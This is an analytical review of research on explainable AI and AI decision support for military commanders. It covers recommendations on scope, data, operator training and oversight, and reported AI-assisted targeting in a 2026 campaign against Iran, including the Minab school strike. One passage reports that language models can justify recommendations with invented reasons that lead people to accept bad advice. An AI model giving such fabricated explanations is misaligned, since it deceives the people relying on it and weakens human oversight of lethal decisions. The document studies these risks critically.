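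The unknown influence on developers is a more serious limit. A company with millions of users can show explanations to some of them and compare their behaviour with everyone else's. Researchers often can't do this because such experiments cost much more than other kinds and live systems are sometimes closed to them, as *A Survey on Trustworthy Recommender Systems* (2022) notes. The 4% of papers with operational evaluations is therefore weak evidence of how often companies run them.

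Companies may well test the effectiveness of their explanations more often than researchers do, but for their own purposes. The same survey describes a large experiment on Amazon's live system that measured whether explanations increased purchases and revenue. Such an experiment can show that explanations increase sales without showing that customers understand the recommendations any better. If it is typical, companies have the means to test for understanding but little commercial incentive to do so, which gives policymakers a stronger reason to set a standard than the research papers alone provide.

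More recently, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and Semenova (2026) analysed papers from three leading machine learning conferences and surveyed people who work with explainable AI. They concluded that explanations rarely influence real-world work, and that people often generate them and then discard them unused. A standard that only made explanations more accurate would not make people more likely to act on them.

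## What does the work on military decision support tell commanders?

People who work with explainable AI often ignore the explanations, but in war the greater worry is that officers will trust AI too readily. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, a 2024 conference paper by Probasco, Burtell, Toner and Rudner, sets out when commanders should rely on AI and when they should be suspicious of it. The four reworked it into the 2025 CSET brief *AI for Military Decision-Making*. They think AI can help commanders see what is happening and plan a response, but they are much more sceptical of systems that claim to predict what people will do.

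The paper's title refers to Croesus, an ancient king who asked an oracle whether to attack Persia. The oracle told him he would destroy a great empire, and he did, but the empire was his own.

A decision support system (DSS) is software that informs or recommends a decision that a person then makes. It might map enemy forces from satellite images, match weapons to targets, plan supply deliveries or forecast political unrest, and many products do several of these jobs. Probasco and colleagues surveyed official statements, research programmes and marketing material. They didn't test any systems, and they acknowledge that they don't know exactly how the systems work. They therefore list failures for commanders to look out for, but don't estimate how often any product fails.

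The authors advise commanders to start by asking whether the system's purpose is clear, whether the data support its conclusions, and how the people using it will understand its output.

### Scope

A system with one narrow job is the easiest to trust. One example in the paper is a system that uses an image to work out which areas a sniper could see. Problems arise when people use a system in conditions nobody tested.

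To illustrate this, the authors show overhead images of Houston, Orenburg in Russia and Liers in Germany. A model trained to find flooded buildings in Houston might do badly in the other two places because their landscapes are very different, which is an example of distribution shift. The example draws on a 2019 study of flood mapping by Rudner and others. The conference paper credits all three images to that study, but the brief gives separate sources for the Russian and German ones, which date from 2024 and 2021. The authors don't report running a model on the three places, so the images only illustrate why one might fail.

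Large language models make scope harder to control. Some early demonstrations presented them as an all-purpose "battle buddy" that could identify enemy units, analyse intelligence and send commands to a drone. Operators would probably use such a tool for tasks it had not been tested on. In the brief, Probasco and colleagues add that a tool's safety also depends on who uses it. A trained intelligence officer might notice a mistake in a machine's summary of reports that a senior commander without the same background would miss.

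The authors contrast forecasting the weather with forecasting uprisings. Meteorologists have long records, good instruments and well-understood physical laws, yet their forecasts are reliable only about a week ahead. Uprisings depend on the decisions of many people, whose thoughts nobody can observe directly. The authors want extra scrutiny for any predictive system, unless it relies on well-understood physics and directly applicable data, as when it calculates where a ballistic missile will land.

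Some uncertainty would remain even with excellent data. Someone who tosses a fair coin thousands of times can become almost sure that it lands heads half the time, but will be no better at guessing the next toss. Rudner and his coauthors call this irreducible uncertainty. They raise it in response to a Russian statement that AI could help by "eliminating uncertainty in situation assessment", and argue that an enemy's next move is uncertain in a similar way. The move may be even harder to predict than a coin toss, since an enemy who learns what the other side expects can do something else.

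They conclude that people must still exercise judgement. This doesn't quite follow, because a person can't predict a coin toss either. A better argument is that somebody has to decide what to do about the uncertainty. Even with more accurate odds, whether to accept a 30% risk of an ambush would depend on how much the mission matters and whose lives are at stake.

### Data

Military data are often patchy. Units with poor communications may not report where they are, while a single busy sensor can flood the system with information about one small area. Enemies hide their most valuable equipment and plant false signals. Social media are also a weak guide to unrest, since users aren't typical of the population and may not act on what they post.

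Uprisings are also rare. Probasco and colleagues estimate that there are at most hundreds of past examples, orders of magnitude fewer than for weather events. Developers sometimes fill such gaps with simulated data. That can work for missiles and ships, because engineers can check the simulation against the real thing, but nobody can check a simulated society in the same way.

The authors consider traditional intelligence analysis more valuable than AI when cases are scarce, because analysts can draw on a richer understanding of the situation. That is plausible, though they don't cite a direct comparison of the two. The older software for modelling battles is also a weak baseline for judging AI. The authors cite a review which found that few such models had ever been adequately validated, apart from those based on physics.

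### How the output sounds to its user

The same evidence can sound more or less certain depending on how a system words it. In the 2024 paper, Probasco and colleagues compare the message "there is a 90% chance of an uprising" with a message that, in 90% of past cases with the same indicators, social unrest followed within a certain number of weeks. They call the first a prediction and the second "awareness", and they think the second gives users a better understanding of the risk.

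The second wording is better because an officer who hears about past cases can ask how many there were and where they occurred. But most of the problem remains, because the screen would show 90% whether unrest followed in 9 of 10 cases or in 90 of 100. Even if the cases were independent and all alike, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 55% to almost 100% with 10 cases, and from about 82% to 95% with 100.

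More cases wouldn't help much if they were unlike the present one. Indicators that preceded unrest in countries with weak police forces might be poor predictors in a country with a strong one. Analysts may also have chosen the indicators because they preceded unrest in those same cases, in which case the 90% would overstate how well they predict it. The message also omits how often unrest occurs without the indicators. If unrest occurs in 85% of all periods of that length, the indicators add very little information.

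The two messages don't describe the same event, since "social unrest" could include a protest that was nowhere near an uprising. A more useful message would give the actual count, the places and dates, and the usual rate of unrest, though a hurried officer might still remember only the 90%. The 2025 brief omits this comparison, which is a pity, because it was the most concrete advice in the work about what a screen should show.

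Language models can also justify a recommendation with invented reasons that match what the user expects to hear. Research cited in the paper found that such explanations can make people more likely to accept bad advice.

People may also defer to a machine against their own judgement or other evidence, a tendency called automation bias. Probasco and colleagues give the example of the Patriot air defence system, batteries of which shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. According to the think tank CNAS (2026), people were "in the loop" both times, but automation was part of the reason they didn't understand how the system was working.

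Organisations can make this worse by cutting the time and staff for a whole decision when software speeds up only part of it. The 2024 paper gives an example from press reports about Lavender and Gospel, two Israeli targeting systems. According to those reports, Israeli personnel used the systems with extensive oversight before October 2023, but policy then changed and they stopped checking targets one by one.

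### The five recommendations

The authors recommend that military leaders:

1. **Set conditions for use.** Commanders should decide when and where their forces may use a system, and should be able to withdraw it when circumstances change. They already do something similar with rules of engagement.
2. **Train and qualify operators.** Training should combine classroom study with practice. Operators of systems involved in lethal decisions could also have to pass an exam.
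3. **Keep certifying whole units.** A qualified operator can still belong to a badly organised unit, so assessments should be frequent, and units should log how well the system works.
4. **Appoint a responsible officer.** Each unit would have someone who knows about AI risks, much as many units already have a weapons safety officer.
5. **Record failures and harm.** The military should share reports with developers and other users, and make at least some of them public.

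All five concern people and procedures. The authors recognise that technical improvements matter, but they assume human oversight will remain essential, and they call people the last line of defence for complying with the laws of war. This focus is also practical, because a commander can order more training or switch a system off but usually can't retrain a supplier's model.

The disadvantage is that the recommendations place few demands on suppliers. The authors warn that commanders may not have access to details of how a system works, yet none of the five recommendations would require its maker to disclose test results. Without those results, a commander would struggle to set sensible conditions for its use.

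The recommendations changed little between the paper and the brief. The authors renamed the "AI safety officer" the "Responsible AI officer", matching the Defense Department's existing Responsible AI Toolkit, and added a central repository for incident reports. They also narrowed the subject to operational decisions, such as coordinating several units, rather than national strategy or aiming a rifle.

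The change of examples matters more. In the brief, Probasco and colleagues moved the Israeli systems Lavender and Gospel to an appendix, where they quote a favourable description of the systems and leave out the reported drop in oversight. In the main text, they instead used a US Navy gun system that can fire by itself but does so only under strict conditions. The gun is a good model of how to control automation but, unlike the Israeli example, it is not evidence of what happens when an organisation is under pressure to move faster.

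### Does a person who approves a target really choose it?

Brianna Rosen and Bill Anderson-Samways doubt that having a human make the final decision is much of a safeguard. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, they argue that these systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it". Suppose a system examines 5,000 sites and gives an officer a ranked list of 50. The officer might check all 50 carefully and reject ten, but would never find out why the other 4,950 were left out, or whether the system had ranked the 50 on bad information.

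This differs from automation bias, in which an officer ignores a reason to doubt the machine. Even a sceptical officer can't question something the system never displayed, so training helps much less here than it does with automation bias. Probasco and her co-authors come close to the objection when they discuss skewed data and invented justifications, but their recommendations don't require a system to show what it left out.

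The usual reply, that commanders have always chosen from options prepared by their staff, has some merit. David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, told Task & Purpose, a military news site, that the critical distinction is between AI "supporting the kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it, and AI controlling it. But a commander can ask a staff officer what they left out and why. A machine may produce options faster than anyone can ask, and a language model's answer may not be the real reason.

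Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose naming one accountable person for each engagement that involves AI-generated targets, reviewing every such target at each stage, and keeping readable records of the system's reasoning. They don't want to ban these systems, but they would write rules for human oversight into Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, which doesn't cover decision support. These measures go further than the five recommendations and would fit alongside them. Reviewing each target would help only if reviewers had information from outside the system.

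### Operational use by 2026

In CSET's July 2026 brief, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe the spread of the Maven Smart System, a decision support system made by Palantir. The US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first tried it in 2020, and the test did not go especially well. By 2022, 20 people using Maven could do targeting work that had taken 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Maven had 20,000 active users by 2025, and every US combatant command had licences by early 2026.

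Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco want similar gains in other areas, such as ammunition delivery and air mission planning, which currently takes 72 hours. They think the main obstacle is that units keep the necessary data in their own slides and spreadsheets. Their report is more enthusiastic than the 2025 brief, though it repeats the brief's warnings about automation bias and about pressure to cut people and time. Those warnings fit awkwardly with the report's view that needing fewer people is a major benefit. To address these risks, they recommend giving language models narrow jobs, certifying operators and continuing to test.

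The US used such systems on a large scale in its campaign against Iran, which began in February 2026. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Maven with Claude, Anthropic's language model, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That averages one every 86 seconds, although many people could have reviewed targets at the same time. The Pentagon's AI chief said that Maven also helped choose which unit should strike and how, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

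On 28 February, a strike hit a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed an estimated 120 children. The US had classified the building as a naval facility years earlier. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on a Los Angeles Times report, says that an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but that the analyst's note never reached the people who needed it. A September 2026 report on US press coverage by the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网) adds that some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it.

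How much AI was to blame for the strike is still disputed. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blamed people, and points out that human reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target. In October, EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the site. The Pentagon had still not published its inquiry at that point.

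Even without that inquiry, the reported failures closely match questions the brief tells commanders to ask, including how often anyone updates the data and what the system is and isn't for. If the reports are right, the data were years old and some staff relied on a check that the supplier says it never promised. Better training might have corrected the second mistake. The case also supports Rosen and Anderson-Samways, because a person's approval adds little protection when it is based on the same outdated record the machine used.

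Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). This could catch some stale records, but it could also lead staff to check less. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warned in July that this may happen if staff assume the system "already cross-checks everything".

Pentagon policy has meanwhile put more weight on speed. Kane and Chaudhry describe a January 2026 strategy that created a board that can waive testing requirements not set by law, and requires the department to adopt frontier models within 30 days of release. A presidential memorandum in June made assurance one of its four pillars but did not put an office in charge of it or direct any funding to it. Thirty days leaves little time to test a model and retrain its users, let alone certify their units.

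### Reception

According to CSET's record of press coverage, an April 2025 MIT Technology Review article about the US military's use of generative AI highlighted a CSET report. The report is almost certainly the military brief, since CSET links its entry for the article to that brief.

There is no clear public sign that any military adopted the five recommendations because of the paper or the brief. Some of the ideas were not new. Probasco and her co-authors cite an existing training programme at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, and the Defense Department's toolkit already called for documenting harm from AI. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) reports that each of the ministry's main organisations nominated a Responsible AI Senior Officer, a title similar to the one in the brief, but they did so in response to the ministry's own policy. These officers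 are senior leaders responsible for whole organisations, whereas Probasco and her co-authors wanted someone in each unit whom an operator could ask for help.
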